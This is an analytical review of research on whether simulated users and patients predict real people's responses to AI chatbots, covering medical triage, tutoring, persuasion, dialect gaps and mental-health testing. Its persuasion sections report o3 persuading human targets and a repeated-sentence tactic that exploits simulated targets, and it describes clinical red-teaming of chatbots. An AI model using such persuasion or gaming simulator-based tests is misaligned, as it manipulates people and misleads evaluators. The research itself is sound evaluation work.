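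The simulated patients also agreed with each other much more than real participants with the same case and chatbot did. For 26 of the 30 case-chatbot pairs, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

### What a slope near zero means

A simulation that overstates success might still distinguish the cases people handle well from the ones they handle badly. To check, the researchers fitted a straight line for each chatbot across the ten cases:

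h = a + b × s

Here s is the simulated patients' accuracy on a case, h is the human participants' accuracy on the same case, and b is the slope. A slope of 1 means that when simulated patients do 10 points better on one case than on another, people also tend to do 10 points better on it. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+, so people tended to do only two or three points better. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, respectively.

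When the slope is near zero, the simulated score doesn't help predict how real people will do. Suppose a company releases its chatbot for kidney stones, where 90 percent of simulated patients name the right condition, but holds it back for gallstones, where only 30 percent do. If the slope is zero, these scores give the company no reason to expect real patients to do better with kidney stones. Raising the pass mark wouldn't help, and neither would subtracting a fixed amount from every score, which would work if simulated patients always did too well by the same margin. *Lost in Simulation* found a similar problem on τ-bench, where simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately hard ones.

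A simulation with a low but nonzero slope can still show which cases are harder for real people. Suppose real people get 30 percent right on every case where simulated patients score 0, and 60 percent right on every case where the simulated patients score 100. The slope is only 0.3 and the simulated rates are wrong by 30 or 40 points, but the simulation separates the harder cases from the easier ones perfectly. The Oxford results for the course of action may contain some useful information of this kind, but the results for conditions show no sign of it.

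Each line is based on ten cases, so the slopes are imprecise. For conditions, the margins of error extend up to 0.33, 0.12 and 0.50, which is consistent with a weak relationship but not with a slope of 1. Each line also compares cases within a single chatbot, so the lines can't show whether simulated patients would have identified the safest of the three chatbots, which a buyer might want to know.

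### How far to trust the trial

With only ten conversations per pair, some uniform results could be due to luck. If simulated patients had a 75 percent chance of choosing the right action, all ten would do so about once in 18 attempts. But luck is very unlikely to explain 26 uniform results out of 30. It is more likely that the ten conversations were ten attempts by the same patient, since they all used the same model, instructions and case. Each human figure comes from about 60 responses by people of different ages, educations and habits. Varied personas might have made the simulated results less uniform, but we can't tell from the trial whether they would also have made them more accurate. The researchers added the simulation after registering their plan for the human study, so it was more exploratory than the rest.

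The participants were also stand-ins for real patients. They didn't have gallstones, but read about the pain in a case written by doctors, and were paid £2.25 for taking part. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency, which could make people more careful or less coherent. Participants also had only the text to consult when answering a follow-up question, while someone who is actually ill can check their own symptoms.

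The written cases probably made the task easier in one respect. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical LLMs usually begin after someone has turned a patient's story into an orderly case, and calls this missing step the "preformulation gap". The Oxford participants had to decide what to pass on, but doctors had already decided what counted as a symptom and put it into words. The trial therefore compares two kinds of stand-in for a patient, and real patients might differ from both.

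### Newer chatbots

The participants used their chatbots between August and October 2024, and chatbots have improved a lot since. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most clinically acceptable answers of three newer models to patients' questions about breathing problems. All three still sometimes underestimated how urgent a problem was, particularly in acute, high-risk cases. But that study tested the models without users, and the Oxford study found that a chatbot's performance alone is a poor guide to its performance with people.

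Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports on a newer study in which 98 real patients at a Boston clinic discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. This result is best compared with the 66 to 73 percent of Oxford conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, rather than the third of participants who named one, though the cases were very different. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the supervising doctors never had to halt a chat on preset safety grounds, although they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no control group without a chatbot, and Google's parent company paid for it. The patients were also about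 to see a doctor, so the chatbot was never their only source of advice.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited people with upcoming appointments through Google's health app between November 2025 and May 2026. It compared two chatbots designed to help patients prepare for a visit with one that had only minimal instructions. This comparison can show whether better design helps patients prepare, which is a different task from deciding at home whether to call an ambulance. These studies are encouraging about newer chatbots, but they don't show whether newer simulated patients would predict people's results any better.

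### Better agreement in tutoring and writing

The best evidence in favor of simulated users comes from less dangerous tasks. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid workers did math problems or wrote documents with one of nine AI assistants. Workers chose their own problem or topic, typically talked with the assistant for more than 20 minutes, and then rated it from 1 to 10. Simulated users attempted the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the assistants in those conversations.

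They compared the two sets of ratings across 27 groups per task, one for each combination of assistant and math difficulty in tutoring, or assistant and document type in writing. Their main measure, Spearman's correlation, is 1 when two sets of scores give the same ranking and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A basic simulated user, given only the task and some background, reached 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. Adding a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences or style raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. The profile also cut the average tutoring message from 90 words to 24, much closer to the human average of 16. A simulated tutoring conversation cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

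GPT-4o built each profile from what the person being simulated had written in their conversations, extracting their habits and what they seemed to understand. This fairly tests whether a simulator can use good information about someone, but a developer testing a new product won't yet have conversations from its users. The 0.77 is therefore better evidence about how well simulators re-create known users than about how well they predict new ones.

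As with other comparisons, an error that is the same for every assistant doesn't affect the correlation. Dou and colleagues also rescaled the human ratings to remove differences in how generous the raters were, which makes sense for ranking but discards information about how satisfied the raters were.

A simulator that can recognize a very weak assistant might still be unable to separate two good ones, which is usually what a company needs when choosing which version to release. When the researchers used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 received average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 for how well they worked with the user on documents. The other, Phi-3 Medium, which is small and old, received 5.57.

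### Persuading a bot and persuading a person

In tests of persuasion or manipulation, a simulated target replaces the person whose mind the AI is trying to change. The most direct comparison of simulated and real targets is *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts about the proposals and withholding others. In one condition the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other the persuader had to find out.

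The first target was a scripted bot that never volunteered information and changed its choice only if the facts justified it. The researchers then replaced the bot with people playing a role with assigned values, and finally with people following their own values. The persuader was either OpenAI's o3 or another person. The table gives the percentage of targets who ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

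| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuader, hidden | o3, visible | Human persuader, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance at persuading the bot, and much worse than human persuaders. With real people, it succeeded about half the time and did better than human persuaders, though that difference was not statistically significant. An evaluator who relied on the bot would have concluded that o3 couldn't persuade anyone without being told what they wanted. In the visible condition, o3 outperformed human persuaders in every test, whether with the bot or with people, but its success rate was only 65 percent with the bot, compared with 94 percent among people with their own values.

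The difference arose largely because people, unlike the bot, volunteered what they wanted to know and may have responded to rhetoric. The researchers worked out that the facts o3 gave the role-players in the hidden condition would have persuaded the bot in only 2 percent of games. The role-players weren't necessarily fooled, since their choices were never worse for their assigned values than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19 percent of games.

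The researchers built the bot to isolate one kind of reasoning, not to resemble a real person, so its failure is unsurprising. The human figures are also uncertain. The analysis excluded more than half the games in both human experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit their values, and the 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games. Still, the gap between 66 and 94 percent is a reason for caution about role-playing participants, including those in Oxford, because people may be harder or easier to influence when the opinions at stake are their own.

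### When the simulated target is a language model

Language models that simulate people have a different weakness. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with human participants about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked the participants after each message how much they agreed. They then tested several persuaders on simulated people. One persuader only repeated the same sentence every turn, stating either that the proposition was true or that it was false.

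An ordinary language model playing the target of persuasion shifted more in response to a repeated sentence than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, its agreement rose from 3 to 92 percent. The repeated sentence ranked second of six persuaders with this target, ahead of four leading AI models. It ranked last when the researchers used a formula to update the target's beliefs. They didn't test it on people, but it would be very surprising if it worked better than real arguments.

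An accuracy check on one proposition had not revealed this. Given a person's starting beliefs, the ordinary simulated target predicted a similar person's final belief with an average error of 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than the 0.151 error from using another person as the guide. The people in that check had talked to GPT-5. A simulator can match people's reactions to one persuader but be badly wrong about their reactions to another. A developer who trains or selects a chatbot using the simulator may therefore be rewarding tactics that work only on the simulator.

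*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) reported that its automated scores for persuasive ability were fairly consistent with results from human studies. Simulated targets may therefore be good enough to compare some persuaders, but a developer would need to check that real people respond similarly to the kinds of persuader being compared.

### A correct rate from wrong predictions

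A simulator can also be right about how often people change their minds but wrong about who does and why. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people state their own opinions, invite others to argue with them, and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their view. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not, and asked eight language models to play the original poster.

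Exactly half of the replies had changed the poster's mind. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted 50.1 percent of all the replies, but it misjudged 43.5 percent of them, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but its agreement with the real posters was still only 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other models were further off in the total number of replies they accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent and GLM-4.7 about 33 percent.

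Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both the models and real people. But real posters were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with the models. An evaluator could use MiniMax-M2.5 to get a good estimate of how often this set of replies works, but many of the replies it flagged as most dangerous would be ones that had failed to persuade real people.

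## Which groups do simulated users represent badly?

A simulation can be right on average but badly wrong about particular groups. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues had people replace the simulated customer in τ-bench's shop, and compared nine groups. Six were American: speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each in three age bands. The other three were adults under 35 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, except that the researchers could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 and over.

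### One simulated customer, nine groups of people

The researchers ran the shop's 115 tasks five times each, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of times the agent had succeeded, from zero to five. Each participant attempted four of the 18, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

When the researchers changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate across all 115 tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. They could not tell whether the newer model was a more capable customer or had seen the tasks in its training data.

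The results with people differed more:

| Group | Age | Calibration error | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| | 35–54 | 11.3 | 52.2% |
| | 55+ | 14.5 | 52.1% |
| AAVE | 18–34 | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| | 35–54 | 21.6 | 39.9% |
| | 55+ | 20.5 | 33.4% |
| India | 18–34 | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 17.6 | 43.7% |

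Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with AAVE speakers. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the Standard English speakers and 20.3 for the AAVE speakers. The gap in success widened with age, from 8 points in the youngest group to 12 in the next and 19 in the oldest. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the researchers estimated that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for the Standard English speakers (a log-odds coefficient of 0.61). Differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that a difference of several points could have gone undetected.

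### Worse service, and a test that missed it

The higher calibration error shows that the simulator's results predicted outcomes for AAVE speakers less accurately. The lower success rate is a separate finding about the agent, which completed fewer tasks for these speakers and would have done so without a simulator.

The second finding partly follows from the first, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated customers, who had no stated dialect, age or country. The agent succeeded with these simulated customers 50 percent of the time, because the researchers had picked equal numbers of tasks from each level of simulated success between 0 and 100 percent. That is almost exactly the rate for Standard English speakers but about 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. A developer who saw only the simulated score would not have known about the gap. However, the simulator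 was not always less accurate for the group with the lower success rate. The agent did slightly better with Indian participants than with Kenyan ones, but the simulator was further off for the Indian participants.

It is less clear that the agent caused the gap. In 45 failed conversations with people, the researchers traced 62 percent of the failures to the user and 24 percent to the agent, compared with 40 and 49 percent in 45 failed simulated conversations. They did not break these figures down by dialect. The agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39 percent of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25 percent of those with Standard English speakers. The agent could have misread a message, or the participant could have misread the instructions. The two groups wrote messages of similar length and politeness, so neither explains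 the gap. The study also can't separate dialect from race, because it kept only White speakers of Standard English and Black speakers of AAVE.

### How firm are the numbers?

The researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using the simulator's own results, which can produce regression to the mean, where extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. Suppose the agent completes a task 20 percent of the time with simulated customers. It has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs (0.8^5 = 0.33), which would put the task in the "impossible" group. If people then succeed at that task 20 percent of the time, the simulator looks 20 points too pessimistic even though it was accurate. This probably explains some of the 31 percent success that American participants had on tasks where the simulated customers had none. It doesn't explain why they had only 39 percent success on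 tasks at the 60 percent level, because the average for all the shop's tasks was above 60 percent and regression would have pushed the result up. But each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of that gap.

Chance also inflates the calibration errors, because random differences add up in them instead of canceling. Forty people doing four tasks each produce about 27 conversations per level. I estimate that even a perfect simulator would show an error of roughly 5 points with a group that size, so differences of two or three points between countries mean little.

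None of this could create the gap in success between the dialects, because both groups drew their tasks at random from the same 18. The gap is the firmest result, at least for this shop and this agent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer agent might have a smaller gap.

A simulation can fail to represent people in at least three ways. The model may have learned too little about them, it may replace them with an average or a stereotype, or its training as an assistant may keep it from reproducing their difficult behavior.

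### Too little data

An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys with those of 60 demographic groups. All the models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. Models tuned with human feedback leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and one of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

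Errors tend to grow as groups get smaller. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) reports a test by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 percentage points. The error was 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump and 30 points for Pacific Islanders. Pollsters also struggle to measure small groups, so part of the 30-point difference may come from error in the survey of real people.

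Training a simulator on real users' messages doesn't fix poor representation if those users are a narrow group. Naous and colleagues trained theirs on ChatGPT conversations from 192 countries, but everyone in them had chosen to use the chatbot and to write in English. They say that non-native speakers in the Middle East, for example, often phrase requests differently from Americans, and they leave simulators for such groups to future work. About 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, according to *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). Few of those people will have written anything a model could learn from.

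### Averages and stereotypes

More text about a group doesn't guarantee a better imitation, because outsiders may have written much of it. Online text rarely identifies its author, and a phrase like "a blind person" may well come from a sighted writer. Wang and colleagues tested whether models pick up the outsider's view. They collected answers from 3,200 people about 16 identities, including from people imagining they belonged to a group they weren't in. They also asked four models to answer as members of each group.

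When the models answered as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers to questions about life in America and political opinions were mostly closer to outsiders' imitations of these groups than to the groups' own answers. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers did not find this pattern on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

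By nearly every measure, the models' answers also varied less than those of real members of the group. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically fell into only three. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, which favors a group's most common answer over its unusual ones. Increasing the randomness in the model's choice of words did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

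These were 2023 models, but the problem has outlasted them. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated answers varied less than human ones on 154 of 164 measures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on surveys from the US and 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group accounts for:

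η² = variation between groups / total variation

Political views accounted for about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 percent among simulated ones.

Models can exaggerate the differences between groups by making the members of each group too alike. Suppose two equally large groups give average answers of 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and members typically differ from their own group's average by 2 points. The variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so η², the share of total variance explained by group, is 1/5, or 20 percent. If a model gets both averages right but its simulated people typically differ from their group's average by only half a point, η² rises to 1/1.25, or 80 percent, and a simulated person's group largely predicts their answer. The models in this study also got the averages wrong, making the gaps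 between groups two to four times too wide.

To check whether the simulation added anything, Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American survey, the table predicted 58.9 percent of individual answers correctly, and no model beat it. On the international survey, every model scored at least 11 points below the table. Larger models were no less prone to stereotyping. The models were much better at estimating the distribution of answers across a whole population, especially when asked for percentages directly. That would help pollsters more than safety testers, who need simulated individuals to converse with the model being tested.

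### Customers who never walk away

The third group that simulated users represent badly is frustrated people, who are defined more by mood than by identity. A simulator built on a helpful assistant tends to stay patient even when it is supposed to act fed up.

The best evidence from people with something at stake is a set of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents seeking a match for an adult child. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) gave a simulator the start of a real conversation, asked it for the customer's next message, and had another model classify that message and the real one. In one example, the real parent wrote "Busy" and the simulator wrote "How much?" Among customers who never paid, 25.1 percent of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones.

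The simulated customers were also much too receptive to pressure. After a sales pitch, 45 percent of real customers seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75 percent of simulated ones. A company that used simulated customers to test whether its agent was too pushy would probably conclude that people didn't mind.

Telling the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested nearly removed the average error. Chen argues that this only shifted the error, because the simulator was now too reluctant when playing people who eventually paid, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. I think part of that difference is unavoidable, because real customers know whether they are interested, while the simulator sees only the conversation so far. Even an ideal simulator, which gave each reply as often as real customers do at that point in the conversation,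 would seem too keen compared with customers who later didn't buy. The simulator's excess enthusiasm before the extra instruction is better evidence of a fault. Nobody has yet checked the classifications by hand, and the results may not apply to more typical purchases than matchmaking for one's children.

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a model's internal activity. They had the model reflect on 720 real conversations, once as the user and once as the assistant, and subtracted its average activity as the assistant from its average activity as the user. The difference was a direction associated with being a user, which pointed away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative". When they pushed the model in that direction as it wrote, its messages became shorter and more casual, and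 its score for resembling a user rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5.

The push was much less useful for simulating people who quit. With it, the model predicted that the user would give up early in 67 percent of conversations, up from 48 percent, but it picked the right moment no more than 6 percent of the time at any strength. With timing that poor, the extra quitting made the simulator no more informative about frustrated people. In math tutoring, the push also exaggerated the habits described in the students' profiles.

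### Does a more detailed persona help?

Adding a missing group's age, race or country to the persona often fails to make the simulated user represent that group well. Santurkar and colleagues found that most models moved somewhat closer to a group's opinions when told to answer as a member, but that the worst mismatches all remained.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a demographic profile, the models agreed best with White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile to models trained as assistants improved agreement with White people and men, but reduced it with Black people, Asian people and women. Agreement fell most on offensiveness. A model told to answer as a Black rater was about 0.3 points further from real Black raters on the five-point scale than a model given no profile.

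This seems to happen because the label triggers an expectation about the group. Black raters found the comments more offensive than the average rater did, but the profile raised the models' ratings by about 1.5 times the real difference. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the "woman" profile also raised the models' ratings. In models that had not yet had assistant training, profiles helped every group on average. The training that makes simulated users too agreeable may therefore also make them more stereotyped. These models rated texts rather than holding conversations, so the size of the effect may be different in conversations.

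Seshadri and colleagues tried something similar in conversation by giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. In a separate trial, they told the simulator to be less polite, and the error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for Standard English speakers. However, they re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels each time, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level in the politeness trial. With only five runs per task, about that many could change level by chance, so I would treat both sets of results as weak evidence.

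Other kinds of detail may work better than demographic labels. In most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, names typical of Black Americans brought the models' answers closer to those of real Black men and women than the labels did, perhaps because names appear beside people's own writing. They also found that when the aim was only to get varied answers, invented biographies with pets and favorite meals usually worked better than race or gender. But more data doesn't always help. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that personas built from people's behavior in one domain rarely predicted survey answers in another better than a single demographic fact did.

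In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) replaced descriptions of a speaker with rates at which the simulated user should show particular stylistic features. Most of the models they tried followed these personas more closely and produced speakers who were easier to tell apart. The researchers caution that a simulated user can follow its persona without sounding natural. The method could suit dialects if someone first measures the rates among real speakers.

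### People missing from the human data too

Some people are hard to simulate because the studies that would expose the problem also leave them out. In the shop study, every participant was at least proficient in English and had to download a log of each conversation and upload it to a form. Someone who finds computers difficult would probably not have finished. The main study of women's crash injuries similarly left out most pregnant women.

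Naous and colleagues note that users often write very little because typing takes effort. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulated customers tend to give more information up front than real ones. Tests with them therefore reveal little about how an agent copes with someone who types only a few words. There is less evidence about users who write in languages other than English. The matchmaking conversations were in Chinese, but the shop study, the rating study and the training data for Naous and colleagues' simulator were all in English.

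Chat logs include people who gave up midway, so a model trained on them can learn when conversations tend to end. Naous and colleagues' simulator scored 64 out of 100 at ending conversations where real users had, while GPT-4o scored 1. But users usually leave without saying why, so someone who left because the chatbot misunderstood them can look the same in a log as someone who got what they came for.

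## Can a simulated person stand in for a vulnerable one?

Researchers can't ethically test an unsafe chatbot on the people it could hurt most, though these people already use chatbots. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 13 to 17 million American adults and 5.4 million young people turn to general-purpose language models for their mental health. Actors playing patients can judge whether a reply was callous, but the conversation won't make them relapse or lose hope. According to Steenstra and colleagues, research on acted patients in clinical training has never shown that they can detect or predict harm from treatment.

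Developers can program a simulated patient to get worse, but it is much harder to find out whether a real patient would have said the same things or got worse too.

### Building a patient

*PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) brought 16 patient simulators into one software framework. Besides following a persona, some track an internal state, such as how resistant the patient feels, and update it after each message. When the researchers paired several simulators with a deliberately dismissive therapist, one ended the session after an average of 5.1 out of a possible 15 turns. It was the only one that could, so the others could not have shown that the therapist was driving patients away.

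Simulated users tend to reveal too much too soon, which matters a great deal when the subject is shame or suicide. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) turns psychiatric case records into profiles that give every fact a disclosure level. The simulated patient may volunteer some facts, mention others when the topic comes up, reveal others only when asked directly, and at first hold back the most sensitive. Two psychology experts interviewed 30 simulated patients built this way and 30 built from the same cases without the extra structure. With the structured profiles, they flagged excessive disclosure in 3 interviews rather than 11, and their average quality rating was 4.50 out of 5 rather than 3.83.

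### Fifteen drinkers and six therapists

In February 2026, Steenstra and colleagues published a framework for what they call automated clinical red teaming, and tried it on alcohol use disorder. They took five types of drinker from a national survey and placed each at three stages of readiness to change, which gave 15 personas, all played by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before each reply, the model assessed the therapist's message against the persona's beliefs, adjusted 1-to-5 scores for ten psychological states such as hopelessness and craving, recorded why they had changed, and chose a way of coping. After each session, a model wrote a journal of the patient's following week and determined whether anything bad had happened, from a relapse to suicide.

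The patients met six "therapists". One was GPT-5 with almost no instructions, and another was the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. Two more were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions in motivational interviewing, a counseling method for people who are unsure about changing. The others were a deliberately cruel chatbot and a government booklet about drinking, which the patients received in installments. Each was paired with 30 patients for up to four weekly sessions, and more common types of drinker appeared more often.

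Every patient of the cruel chatbot quit after one session, so the test could detect gross malpractice. The other results were stranger:

| Therapist | Harmful events | Suicides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, almost no instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, counseling instructions | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| GPT-5, counseling instructions | 362 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 |

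GPT-5 did worse with counseling instructions than without them. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist may have weakened the model's general safety behavior. But there were fewer suicides with the instructions than without them, though no difference in suicide counts was statistically significant.

The booklet's results are a reason to doubt that any of these numbers predict what would happen to real patients. Four of its 30 simulated readers killed themselves within a month, as did 13 of the 150 simulated patients in the whole table, or about 9 percent. A real booklet could not have such an effect without anyone noticing. The model that wrote the journals had instructions to select plausible harmful events from a list, which may have encouraged it to find some. If this inflated all the therapists' counts about equally, their order could still be right, but the study has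 no real patients to check it against.

Six professionals and three graduate students, all with experience or knowledge of treating addiction, reviewed 30 of the first sessions. Their average realism rating was 3.77 out of 5. They were least convinced that the patients could pass for real ones (3.47), and one compared the dialogue to "a dramatic Disney movie". They rated the journals and harmful events highest (4.27). But a story that ends in a suicide attempt can be believable on its own, and each reviewer read only three or four cases, too few to notice that such stories were far too common.

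The researchers also had the simulated patients fill in clinical questionnaires, and the answers closely followed the traits in their personas. Like the certification of a crash test dummy, this check shows that a simulated patient matches its specification.

### The average patient

*The Average Patient* (2026), a study from the University of Notre Dame and Simon Fraser University, compares simulated patients with real people who have the same total score on a questionnaire. Its main example is the PHQ-9, which asks how often someone has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27.

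People can reach the same total in very different ways. One person might have three symptoms nearly every day (poor sleep, exhaustion and loss of interest in everything) and no others, which scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Another might have all nine symptoms, each on several days, and also score 9. A clinician would want to treat them differently, and a chatbot that assesses patients should be able to tell them apart.

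The researchers' average-patient hypothesis is that a model doesn't invent a particular person. It answers each question at the level typical of the named condition and severity. For depression, where all nine symptoms are typical, the same level would then serve for every question:

| Severity in the persona | Typical answer | Predicted total | Official range | Median total from the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
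| Mild | 1 | 9 | 5–9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 2 | 18 | 10–14 | 17 |
| Severe | 3 | 27 | 20–27 | 25 |

The prediction is close for moderate and severe depression but too low for mild depression. It also explains why a "moderately" depressed simulated patient usually scores above the moderate range. Few real people with moderate depression have every symptom often enough to answer 2 to everything, even though that sounds like a moderate response.

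To measure variety, the researchers compared pairs of people with the same total and added up the differences between their answers:

D = average of Σ |x_k − y_k|

Here x_k and y_k are the two people's scores for symptom k. The two people who each scored 9 differ by 2 points on three symptoms and by 1 point on the other six, so their difference is 12. Two people who both scored 1 on every symptom would differ by 0.

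The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against eight samples of real people, the main one being a US health survey of 41,714 adults. At totals from 15 to 24 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, two real people differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two patients simulated by the same model. Across all the questionnaires, which also covered anxiety, trauma and eating disorders, real people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients. In at least 99 percent of the models' PHQ-9 answer sheets in that range, the simulated patient reported every symptom other than suicidal thoughts, compared with about half to three-fifths of real people with the same totals.

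Simulated patients underreported some symptoms. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, real people reported fainting spells in 76 percent of cases and simulated patients in 21 percent. This also fits the hypothesis, because the average patient doesn't have fainting spells.

Simulated patients can differ from one another only through what the personas tell the model and through chance in the individual answers. The researchers express this as an "information budget", measured in bits:

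H(all answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(answer k, given the persona)

H measures variety in bits. A persona that names one of four severities contributes at most 2 bits. Chance could add as much as 2 bits per PHQ-9 answer, but the models' answers contained only 0.29 to 0.73 bits on average, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores. Over nine questions, a simulated patient's variety is equivalent to at most 6 to 97 equally likely answer sheets. The corresponding figure for real people is about 1,300 to 12,500.

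Making the answers more random doesn't solve the problem, because real symptoms tend to occur in groups. When the researchers added enough random noise to make the simulated patients vary as much as real people, the pattern of symptoms that occurred together bore almost no resemblance to the real one.

### Better actors than the models

Clinical psychologists study faking by asking healthy people to pretend to be ill. *The Average Patient* uses data from one such experiment, in which university students answered 20 questions about symptoms that can follow a traumatic event. Of the students, 69 had been injured, 46 were uninjured and answered honestly, and 39 were uninjured but were told to fake an injury for a tuition discount.

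The fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals, a difference within the margin of error. For the 17 models, the ratio was never above 0.37. A statistical classifier could distinguish 16 of the models from injured students but could not distinguish the fakers from them, though it had few injured students to learn from. People can evidently pretend to be ill without claiming every symptom. This small study covered only one kind of complaint, but it suggests that a human actor may produce a more realistic mix of symptoms than a language model does.

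### A test with no healthy answers

If every simulated patient has every symptom, evaluators can't test whether a chatbot recognizes when a symptom is absent. In one study, an AI system interviewed simulated patients and filled in the PHQ-9 from the conversation. When the personas specified only a severity, the first eight symptoms were almost never absent (0 to 0.3 percent). A tool that reported every symptom in every patient would have looked just as good as the AI system.

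The researchers then gave the simulator a real survey respondent's answers as private background and let it put them into words. These simulated patients lacked 18.8 percent of the symptoms, so a tool that always says yes would have been correct on about 81 percent of symptoms. The interviewing system was correct on 96 to 98 percent.

The severity-only patients also made the system look worse at judging how ill people were. It placed 20 to 26 percent of them in the severity range given in their persona, compared with 42 to 61 percent of patients with real profiles. Much of the apparent error came from the patients, who described more severe depression than their persona specified. A developer could easily have responded by adjusting the system so that it underrated the severity of everyone's depression.

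Supplying a real profile restored half to two-thirds of the variety in the interviews. Simpler changes helped less. These are the median results for seven models filling in the questionnaire directly:

| What the simulator received | Variety as a share of real people's |
|---|---|
| One line naming the severity | 16% |
| The same, plus a biography | 23% |
| The same, plus a reminder that people differ | 29% |
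| A target total instead of a severity | 35% |
| A target total and five real answer sheets | 48% |

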